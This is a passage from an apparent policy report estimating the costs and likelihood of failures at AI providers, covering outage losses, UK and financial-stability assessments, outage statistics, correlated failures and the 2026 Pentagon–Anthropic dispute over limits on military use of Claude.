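Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted about one in four Fortune 500 companies, which lost an average of $43.6 million each. Average losses ranged from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. An airline needs working computers to assign crews and check in passengers, whereas a factory can often keep its machines running for a day without them.

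Companies hit by the same fault also recovered at different speeds. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and told investors it had lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million. The total of $550 million is almost four times Parametrix's average for airlines. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty update within about 80 minutes, so nearly all of Delta's loss came from the time it took to recover. In the loss model, d should therefore run until the customer's work is back to normal.

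The $5.4 billion figure leaves out smaller companies, foreign companies, public services and passengers' time, so the worldwide loss was larger. Insurance did little to spread the loss. Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover no more than 10% to 20%, and Gorelick (2024) reported that the insurance specialists Guy Carpenter and CyberCube also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, on 20 October 2025 is more like the failure of an AI provider because customers lost a service they rented. A fault in an automated system left one of AWS's databases in northern Virginia without a working network address, and other AWS services that relied on the database failed too. Full recovery took about 15 hours. The services affected included Snapchat, the games platform Roblox and several British banks.

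CyberCube's preliminary estimate of the insured loss from the AWS outage was $38 million to $581 million. Such estimates combine data on which companies rely on AWS with the terms of their insurance policies. Many policies pay only after a waiting period of several hours, so the insured loss can be small even if a whole economy loses a morning's work. The top of CyberCube's range is close to the bottom of Parametrix's estimate of insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage, $540 million to $1.08 billion, although that estimate covers only Fortune 500 companies.

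Neither event lasted nearly as long as the Fable suspension. The June 2024 cyberattack on CDK Global is a better guide to a failure of two or three weeks. About 15,000 North American car dealers used CDK's software for sales, repairs and finance. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the dealers' direct losses at $1.02 billion, or roughly $68,000 each, including lost profits, extra staff and IT costs, and interest on unsold cars. The losses were smaller than they could have been because many dealers kept selling with paper forms and some customers bought their cars a few weeks later.

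| Event | Time to recover | Estimated loss | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Hours to about five days | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft |
| CDK Global attack, June 2024 | About two weeks | $1.02 billion | Direct losses of car dealers |
| AWS outage, October 2025 | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million | Insured losses only |

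AI services also have much smaller faults. On 17 July 2026, a billing error stopped users from selecting Fable 5. Banerjee's *Is Claude's Fable 5 down?* reports that complaints on the tracking site Downdetector peaked at more than 400. Complaint counts help show when a fault began, but they are almost no use for estimating V, because a report from a student counts the same as one from a bank.

A complete AI outage today would probably cost less per hour than the 2024 CrowdStrike outage did, since most companies can still run without AI. This could change if AI agents took over the tasks that stopped in 2024, such as assigning airline crews.

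### Britain's assessment of losing frontier models

The Fable suspension led the British government to study how much harm a longer loss would do. Ministers asked the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade for an urgent assessment of the damage to the economy and cybersecurity if Britain lost access to new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, which cites a Financial Times report. The work was under way by August 2026 and due within weeks, but the government doesn't appear to have published the results.

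A country can lose access to new models while keeping the ones it already uses. Existing work then continues, and the harm is a delay in future gains. A British government source told the Financial Times that even a few weeks without new models would hurt the economy.

The UK government's forecast of AI's benefits gives a sense of the amounts involved. In an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AI adoption and data investment could add between £55 billion and £140 billion to Britain's output in 2030. The central estimate for adoption is £120 billion, though he called the estimates "hugely uncertain".

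Suppose the benefit grows steadily to £120 billion a year over four years, and that all of it comes from new models. Each year then adds £30 billion to annual output. After an 18-day pause, output would be running about £1.5 billion a year below its expected path. If Britain caught up as soon as access returned, the total loss would be only about £36 million, because the gap would have grown from zero and lasted only 18 days. If Britain stayed 18 days behind, it would lose £1.5 billion every year. The speed of catching up therefore matters far more than the pause itself. Both figures are probably too high, since much of the benefit would come from wider use of existing models.

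Losing all AI for 18 days in 2030 would cost Britain about £5.9 billion if output fell to what it would have been without AI. This uses the central estimate of AI's benefit, £120 billion a year, or about £330 million a day. The loss could be larger, because a company that adopts AI may close the department that used to do the work and can't reopen it in a day.

### Financial stability

An AI provider's failure may harm banks beyond interrupting their own work, because they owe one another money at fixed times. Suppose Bank A's payment checks rely on an AI service that fails, and it can't send £2 billion to Bank B by the afternoon deadline. Bank B may have planned to use that money for its own payments, and would then have to borrow or pay late, even if it has never used the AI service. Bank A still has the £2 billion, so the losses come from emergency borrowing, missed deals and, if people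 begin to doubt the banks, withdrawals by depositors.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that if many banks relied on the same outside AI models for customer services and couldn't move quickly to others, an outage could leave people unable to make urgent payments. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had listed dependence on third parties and concentration among providers as one of the main AI-related vulnerabilities in November 2024. Its follow-up report in October 2025 found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) recommended in October 2024 that regulators have financial firms map how their data, models and infrastructure depend on one another.

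These reports explain how a loss could spread but don't estimate its size. A survey of British firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024 gives some idea of their exposure. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and the three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all providers named. But the firms rated only 16% of their uses as highly important to the business and 62% as of low importance. The share of important uses has probably risen since then, because AI is changing quickly.

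In May 2026, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said that frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner can do in cyber operations. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes their warning that malicious use could threaten financial stability. This danger comes from working AI, but it would make the loss of a provider worse if a bank's defenders needed the missing model while its attackers had another.

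The Bank is also watching the money that investors have lent to build AI. Information Matters reports that by July 2026 the Bank counted frontier AI as a financial-stability risk, and noted that the largest cloud companies had issued more bonds in six months than in all of 2025. If a provider with $100 billion of debt went bankrupt and its lenders recovered 60%, they would lose $40 billion even if a buyer kept every data centre running. An analyst should record lenders' losses separately from customers' losses, because either can happen without the other.

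### Slow harms

Dependency can also erode people's skills while the service works perfectly. If lost skill explains the whole fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study described earlier, doctors working without AI would miss growths in about 600 more patients in every 10,000. This decline would do little harm unless the AI became unavailable, in which case it would do a great deal.

The loss model can include the effect of skills lost through lack of practice. If AI raises productivity by 57%, workers who return to their old methods lose 36% of their output. If lack of practice has also made them 20% slower than they were before AI, they produce 0.8/1.57, or 51%, of their output with AI and lose 49%, so the same outage does about a third more damage. Skills can take years to rebuild, particularly if a profession has stopped training beginners.

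Higher prices are another slow harm, and the cost of switching limits how far they can rise. Suppose a company pays its provider $10 million a year, would have to spend a one-time $6 million to switch, and plans three years ahead. If rivals charge the old price, the provider can raise its price by up to $2 million a year, or 20%, before the company would save money by leaving.

Most of that $2 million passes from the customer to the provider, which may well be unfair but isn't a loss to society. Society loses when customers give up uses that were worth more than they cost to supply. If a price rise of $2 per task leads customers to drop a million tasks, and the value of those tasks above the old price is spread evenly between zero and $2, the lost value is about $1 million. Adding the full price increase to the damage from outages would exaggerate the harm.

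Providers' influence over public decisions is the hardest of these harms to measure. A government whose tax office or hospitals rely on one company may hesitate to fine it, and that hesitation would not appear in records of outages or spending. Britain's Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, has warned of a broader loss of influence. CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn* reports the council's view that without urgent action Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology.

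Companies that sell AI also supply some of the evidence that governments rely on. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan said that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. According to UK Parliament's record of an MP's question, this figure came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned. The government's later estimate was much lower, at £55 billion to £140 billion, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. The BCC's scenarios also rest on research by an AI company, Anthropic. Neither case proves that a company distorted a decision, but a government that overestimates the benefits of AI may accept too much dependence to get them.

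These harms accumulate, so a yearly estimate is better than an estimate per event. An influence that costs the public $200 million a year may go unnoticed, but over 27 years it does as much financial damage as the 18-day failure that costs $5.4 billion.

### What a catastrophe would require

The expert survey discussed earlier classed a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The loss model shows how far a provider failure would have to go to reach the financial threshold:

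| Dependent work per day | Share lost | Days | Knock-on loss per dollar of direct loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 30% | 18 | None | $5.4 billion |
| $1 billion | 30% | 333 | None | $100 billion |
| $10 billion | 50% | 20 | None | $100 billion |
| $20 billion | 50% | 5 | $1 | $100 billion |

The US economy produces about $80 billion a day, so $10 billion is around an eighth of daily output. Roughly that share would depend on AI if the BCC's high scenario, with AI in 12% of work tasks, came true in the United States. If all AI then stopped and workers returned to their old methods, producing 36% less on those tasks, direct losses would reach $100 billion after about four weeks.

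A failure of one model developer would be very unlikely to do this much damage, because customers could move to another. An outage would have to disable most providers at once, or a cloud that most of them share, and last for weeks. Repairing a software fault usually takes hours or days, but an outage caused by the physical destruction of data centres, a government order or a legal dispute could last much longer.

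The chip layer could produce the largest loss, though more slowly. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, partly because the supply of advanced chips would collapse. Only part of that loss would come from dependence on AI providers. The estimate also includes the effects of sanctions, interrupted trade and falling markets, and the chip shortage would stop the production of cars and phones as well as AI servers.

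Deaths have to be estimated separately from lost revenue, which may harm nobody's health, because even a cheap service may keep patients alive. Evidence from computer failures in hospitals suggests that losing an AI provider could plausibly cause some deaths. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found signs of network disruption during the CrowdStrike outage at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could examine, but they detected it from outside and didn't measure harm to patients. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) studied harm to patients from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. They estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, between 2016 and 2021. Such an attack can disable medical records and laboratory systems together, which is far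 worse than losing one AI tool.

An AI outage would kill people only if staff or machines relied on the service for urgent decisions and had no fallback that worked in time. Suppose an AI system helps decide which emergency patients doctors see first, in hospitals that together treat 50,000 emergency patients a day. If losing it raises each patient's risk of death by one in 10,000, five more people die each day, or 90 in 18 days. At that rate, a million deaths would take almost 550 years.

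Deaths on the catastrophic scale would therefore need a second disaster, such as a long loss of electricity or water across several countries. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that frontier AI is becoming important to both attackers and defenders of computer networks, so the withdrawal of models threatens Britain's ability to protect its critical infrastructure. For a withdrawal to kill large numbers of people, attackers would need to keep a comparable model, break into the systems that control power or water, and do damage that engineers couldn't repair for weeks. Defenders would also have to be unable to use another model, although they could have done so when Fable 5 was unavailable.

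## How likely are provider failures of different sizes?

Most organisations that use an AI provider can expect it to fail for at least an hour this year, but the leading providers have never all failed at the same time for a month, so each size of failure needs its own estimate.

| Event | Usual or likely causes | Record in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One provider has a fault for minutes or hours | Software errors, overload, cloud faults | Hundreds of cases |
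| Several providers have faults in the same hours | A shared cloud or network | A few cases |
| One provider withdraws a model for weeks | Government order | One case, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| One leading provider stops completely for weeks | Insolvency, cyberattack, war | No known case |
| Several leading providers stop for weeks | War, law, a shared technical failure | No known case |

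### How often AI services fail

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 3,085 separate AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026 at 17 companies that develop their own models. Of these, 709 affected software developers and lasted between one hour and 24 hours. Anthropic had 303 of them (about 166 a year), averaging 2.8 hours each, and OpenAI had 175 (about 96 a year), averaging 5.1 hours.

The companies' own availability figures look much better. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT in the 90 days to early September 2026, a loss of just under eight hours. Anthropic reported 99.4% for its Claude chatbot, a loss of about 13 hours. Reliability also changes quickly. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives 99.05% for Anthropic's API in the 90 days to late April, a loss of about 20 hours. By early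 September the figure was 99.5%, or about 11 hours.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Wu's. In Wu's data, OpenAI's 175 disruptions total 887 hours, which is 5.5% of the whole period, or about 120 hours in every 90 days. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. Wu counts an incident's full length even if only some requests failed, while Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* that OpenAI weights a partial outage at about 30% of a major one. In their data, the Claude chatbot had 3,017 minutes of outage before this weighting and 983 minutes after it. OpenAI also notes that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so one customer's experience may differ.

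Incident counts have similar problems. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened 35 hourly reports during a single outage in July 2026, and Wu merged them into one. IsDown's *Amazon AI vs OpenAI* warns that a service may report more incidents because it is more open rather than less reliable. Companies write their own status pages, and on 3 September 2026 users complained about ChatGPT, Claude and Grok before the official notices appeared.

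Counts of user complaints are independent of the companies but biased by growth in users. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that days of high disruption at four AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. Ookla, which runs the complaint site Downdetector, counts a day when complaints exceed ten times the service's median. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* attributes 39 of the 51 days to Claude, which had almost no complaints in early 2025. A service that gains users quickly can pass ten times its old median without becoming less reliable, so the rise exaggerates how much more likely disruptions became.

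### How long the failures last

Chu and colleagues collected 365 incident reports from OpenAI and 141 from Anthropic, up to August 2024. Their data give an exceedance curve for outage length, which here means the share of incidents that last longer than each duration.

| Longer than | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 63% |
| 3 hours | 26% | 17% |
| 10 hours | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| 24 hours | 6.0% | 7.7% |

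For a provider with 100 incidents a year, each percentage equals the number of incidents per year expected to last longer than the corresponding time. The data are old, but Wu's averages for 2025 and 2026 also show Anthropic failing more often and OpenAI taking longer to recover.

The curve falls steeply up to ten hours and then flattens. If engineers were equally likely to fix a fault in every hour, the drop between three and ten hours would imply that about 0.7% of OpenAI's incidents last more than a day. The actual share is nine times as high. Some faults may be much harder to fix than others, or companies may leave minor problems open because few customers notice them. Wu's registry supports the second explanation, because the 18 incidents longer than a day that Wu excluded from the analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic concerned administrative and compliance functions.

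Other kinds of outage seem to last longer. The Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) found that 55% of the data-centre and IT outages that became public in 2025 ended within 12 hours, so up to 45% lasted longer. That is several times the share of AI incidents that lasted more than ten hours. But the outage figure is based on news reports and leaves out trivial outages, so it can't show how likely a typical fault is to last a long time. The share of outages that lasted over 48 hours rose for the second year running, which suggests that the longest outages are becoming more common among those that reach the news.

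### From a day to a month

The table ends at 24 hours, so any estimate for longer failures depends on an assumption about the curve's tail, the part that describes rare, extreme failures. The probability of longer failures falls very quickly in a thin tail, but slowly enough in a heavy tail that extreme failures remain plausible.

Suppose a provider has six incidents a year that last more than a day. If each of these continues for another three days on average, with a constant chance of ending, the number that last more than d days is

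N(d) = 6 × e^(−(d − 1)/3)

This curve has a thin tail. A simple heavy-tailed curve is N(d) = 6/d, in which doubling the length halves the number of incidents.

| Longer than | Thin tail, incidents per year | Heavy tail, incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 | 6 |
| 7 days | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 30 days | 0.0004 | 0.2 |

For incidents of up to a week, the curves are almost identical, and a provider would need many years of records to tell them apart. At 30 days they differ by a factor of more than 500. The thin tail implies one incident of that length every 2,600 years, and the heavy tail one every five years.

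Most long incidents affect only minor functions, so neither figure is the probability of losing a whole provider for a month. If one in 50 of them disabled the main service (also a guess), a month-long loss would happen about once in 250 years with the heavy tail and once in 130,000 years with the thin one.

No such loss has happened so far, but that is weak evidence about how likely one is. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each sold access to language models for about four years, they have 12 provider-years between them. An event with a 22% chance each year for each provider would still have a 5% chance of never happening in that time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). We can therefore rule out a very high probability, but we can't tell 5% a year from 0.005%.

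One good reason to expect a heavy tail is that month-long failures usually have different causes from short ones. Donnellan and colleagues list ten major outages from 2025. The two that clearly lasted more than a month were both ransomware attacks. One stopped the retailer Marks & Spencer's online sales for 46 days, and the other closed the carmaker Jaguar's manufacturing and dealership systems for five weeks. Records of software errors that engineers fixed in two hours are almost no help in estimating how often such attacks will succeed.

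### Failures at several providers at once

A customer with two providers loses service only when both are down at the same time. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that disables both. They are then down together for 0.1% of the time from the shared cause alone. The remaining 0.9% at each provider is still independent and adds 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%. The total is roughly 0.11%, or nine and a half hours a year, which is 11 times as much as before. With q for each provider's downtime and β for the share that comes from a common cause, the calculation is

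P(both down) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

A third provider would help very little if the common cause affected it too. Independent failures would almost never disable all three at once, but the shared 0.1% would remain, so the customer would still lose nearly nine hours a year. Reducing the shared causes would help more. With two providers, cutting β from 10% to 1% reduces the time when both are down from 0.11% to 0.02%, while halving each provider's downtime reduces it only to about 0.05%.

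The real value of β is unknown. Chu and colleagues observed no correlation between different companies' failures, and they note that OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Google's. But their counts are too small to establish whether the failures are correlated. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one, or 24%, compared with 11% of all days. OpenAI's API, however, had an outage on only 1 of the 25 days when Anthropic's did, which is below its usual rate. Outages on the same day also may not have overlapped.

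On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had faults within a few hours. The longest incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped for 78 minutes. Given the availability the companies reported for the 90-day reporting period, independent failures would have overlapped for about three minutes in total. If all the lost time came from partial outages, which count for 30% of their duration, the expected overlap rises to 31 minutes. The overlap on that day was therefore between 2.5 and 28 times what chance would predict for the full 90 days, though people noticed the day because it was unusual.

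Nobody has confirmed a shared cause. Many press reports blamed a Microsoft cloud region, but Notebookcheck found that Microsoft's public record listed no fault there that day. The number of services affected is also disputed. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, lists Google's Gemini among them, but Google issued no outage notice.

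Several real causes could disable more than one provider:

- **Cloud regions and networks:** Wu found that faults at a cloud supplier accounted for 27% of developer disruptions with a stated cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined Microsoft's services, also found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in language-model services. A fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude in November 2025.
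- **Chips and software:** many data centres use the same Nvidia processors and the software that controls them, so one faulty update could affect several clouds.
- **Power:** data centres in one region share an electricity grid. Donnellan and colleagues report near misses in which very large data centres could have caused major grid failures.
- **Law:** one government can restrict several providers at once, as the US government did with new Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026.

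The 27% figure is weak evidence because 95% of the companies' status reports give no cause. If that proportion held for the 709 disruptions, only about 35 would have a known cause. Also, a cloud fault affects two providers only if both use that cloud.

Customers who all switch to the same backup could also overload it, and overload already accounts for 19% of the stated causes in Wu's registry.

### Cut-offs, insolvency, war and cyberattack

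Technical faults recur under fairly similar conditions, so past rates are a reasonable guide to the near future. Deliberate cut-offs, bankruptcies, wars and attacks depend on people's decisions, and few or none have yet stopped a leading AI provider.

The best precedent for a government cut-off is the 18-day suspension of Fable 5. One case in 12 provider-years would suggest a rate of about 8% a year for each provider, but with a single case the 95% interval runs from one event in about 470 provider-years to almost one in every two. The order also covered only two new models, so it is even weaker evidence about the loss of a whole provider. Future rates will depend on who governs the United States and how dangerous officials think the next models are.

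Governments cut off internet access much more often. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* counts three shutdowns in Iraq and ten in Sudan in the second quarter of 2026, all to prevent cheating in national exams. Each lasted about 90 minutes in Iraq and three and a half hours in Sudan. These shutdowns show that some governments accept brief, nationwide disruption for a minor purpose, but they are weak evidence about whether the US government would cut off an ally's access to AI for a month.

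Companies have also cut off customers, or threatened to, as in the three disputes with actual or expected competitors described earlier. But these companies have millions of customers, so an ordinary hospital or bank is far less likely to be cut off than the publicity makes it seem.

Estimates of insolvency risk usually start with how often companies default on their debts. In the credit-rating agency S&P's long-run figures, about 0.1% of companies with good ratings and nearly 4% of those with poor ones default in a given year. At 4% a year, the chance of a default within five years is about 18%. But these averages include few companies with commitments to buy computing power as large as those of AI developers. A default also seldom stops a service at once, because a court or a buyer can keep it running, though in 2013 the American cloud-storage company Nirvanix gave its customers about two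 weeks to remove their data before it closed. AI developers also rely on some of the same investors, so a loss of confidence could bankrupt several of them together.

Amazon said in March 2026 that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The outage tracker IsDown still listed faults in Amazon's cloud regions in both countries as open about nine months after they began, but it lists no cause, and companies sometimes leave entries open after most customers have recovered. In 2025, a fire in a South Korean government data centre disrupted hundreds of systems and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data, according to Donnellan and colleagues. These cases are weak precedents for the loss of a leading AI provider, because such a provider can move some of its work to other regions.

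A war over Taiwan would threaten the supply of chips to every provider. The best-known forecast came from Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, who told the Senate in March 2021 that the threat to Taiwan could become real within six years. We can't estimate the probability of a war from his statement, because he gave no figure and a threat may not lead to an invasion or a blockade.

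The closest precedents for a provider failure caused by a cyberattack are the stoppages at Marks & Spencer, Jaguar and the car-dealer software company CDK, which lasted from about two weeks to 46 days. They show that attackers can disable a large company for that long, but not how often they would succeed against an AI developer with strong security staff and far more attractive secrets. New models help both attackers and defenders, so the rate could also change within months, and an annual probability based on attacks in 2025 may already be out of date.

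### Likelihood and scale can change separately

Growing reliance can make failures more harmful without making them more frequent. For example, in Wu's study of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain, an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic cut the number of operators releasing new trading programs by about a third that day (95% interval 8% to 51%). Programs already in use kept trading because they didn't need an AI model to make each trade. If traders redesigned those programs to consult a model before each trade, an equally likely outage would stop the trading too.

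Data centre outages are becoming less likely but more expensive. In surveys that Donnellan and colleagues report, the share of operators who had suffered an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. Costs are rising mainly because more businesses and services can depend on a single site.

The total number of failures can grow even as the risk at each site falls. Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) says this has happened with data-centre outages. If 1,000 sites each have a 5% chance of failing in a year, the expected number of failures is 50. With 2,000 sites and a 4% chance, it is 80.

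Better engineering can make large failures less likely without making them less harmful. After its failures in 2025, Cloudflare stopped sending configuration changes to its whole network at once for products that handle customers' traffic. It now introduces them gradually and reverses them if monitoring detects a problem. Most bad changes should therefore affect only part of the network, but a failure of the whole network would still do as much harm as before because the same number of people depend on it.

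Growing reliance can cancel out such improvements. Anthropic's API had about 20 hours of downtime in the 90 days to late April 2026 and about 11 hours in the 90 days to early September. If the value of the work that depended on it had doubled between those periods, and customers' backups had not improved, the expected loss would have been slightly higher in the second period.

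## How do the two harms affect each other, and what reduces them?

A government can cause a provider failure, as the US government did when it ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Providers can also limit a government's power, because officials who use AI depend on companies that may refuse their requests.

### One provider or many

A ruler who wants to misuse AI might demand that AI companies help with something, such as tracking political opponents, or that they cut someone off, such as an opposition newspaper that uses AI for research and translation. The ruler needs only one willing company to get help, but the newspaper keeps some access unless every company obeys.

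Suppose each company refuses an improper demand with probability r, independently of the others. With N companies, the chance that at least one agrees to help is 1 − rᴺ, and the chance that all of them cut off the newspaper is (1 − r)ᴺ. If r is 50%, the results are:

| Companies | At least one helps the ruler | All cut off the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

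Having more providers therefore protects the newspaper but makes any one company's refusal a weaker check on the state. In practice, refusals aren't independent, because a government that punishes one company may frighten the rest. If threats lowered each company's chance of refusing (r) from 50% to 20%, the chance that three companies would all cut off the newspaper would rise from 12.5% to 51%.

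In September 2025, Microsoft stopped supplying some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. The *Guardian* had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. It also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's refusal may have delayed the unit and cost it money without ending the surveillance.

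Governments can also act against people through their technology providers. According to press reports, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who could set limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

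In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said he would label the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The Act lets the government direct private production for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk would treat it as a danger to national security, while using the Act would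 treat it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The Pentagon needed longer and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

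Hegseth's formal decisions of 3 March relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: the judge suspends the government's actions | 8 April: the judges leave the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

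In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair process, and that the law used to justify this label didn't cover Anthropic's conduct. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The law in the Washington case is broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that it covers people who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Two of the three judges held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa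 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

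The court doesn't appear to have decided by December 2026, so the label remains in force. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but that the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk and disruption. These companies could lose a provider because of a dispute they weren't part of.

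### Who should limit the state's use of AI?

The Pentagon argues from democratic authority, since voters elect the president, who appoints its leaders, while nobody elects the head of an AI company. Under Secretary Emil Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits, which could delay an urgent operation. Even a customer who has read the contract also can't easily predict what a model will refuse to do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Neomi Rao, one of the Washington judges, calling the technology "a fundamental black box".

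Anthropic argues from its knowledge of the product and from gaps in the law. A rule that allows all lawful uses prohibits only what the law already prohibits. If a government can legally buy records of people's locations and purchases from data brokers, AI could use them to assemble a profile of every citizen, while human analysts could study only a few people closely. Until legislators or courts respond, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to this kind of surveillance.

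It is undisputed in the California case that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see what users ask it, alter it or shut it down. The company therefore couldn't sabotage an operation in progress. But it also couldn't detect a breach of its terms, so those terms were a weak check on the state.

Refusals that developers train into a model are a stronger check, because they work even when nobody at the company is monitoring the model's use. These refusals were part of what worried the Washington judges. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the judges considered it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates.

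Critics of the ruling fear its effect on other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the court the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now reach domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. But a think tank aligned with Trump has urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose, according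 to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere and keep full authority over its armed forces. If it also bans its contractors from unrelated business with that supplier, it makes refusing its demands so expensive that other companies may not risk it. The case for letting a government choose its suppliers is therefore much stronger than the case for letting it punish companies that refuse its demands.

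However, citizens cannot depend on limits set by either side, because Anthropic can rewrite its terms and a defence secretary can rewrite the department's policies. A law would bind every supplier and be harder to change, but legislators would have to agree on it.

### Why the probabilities can't simply be multiplied

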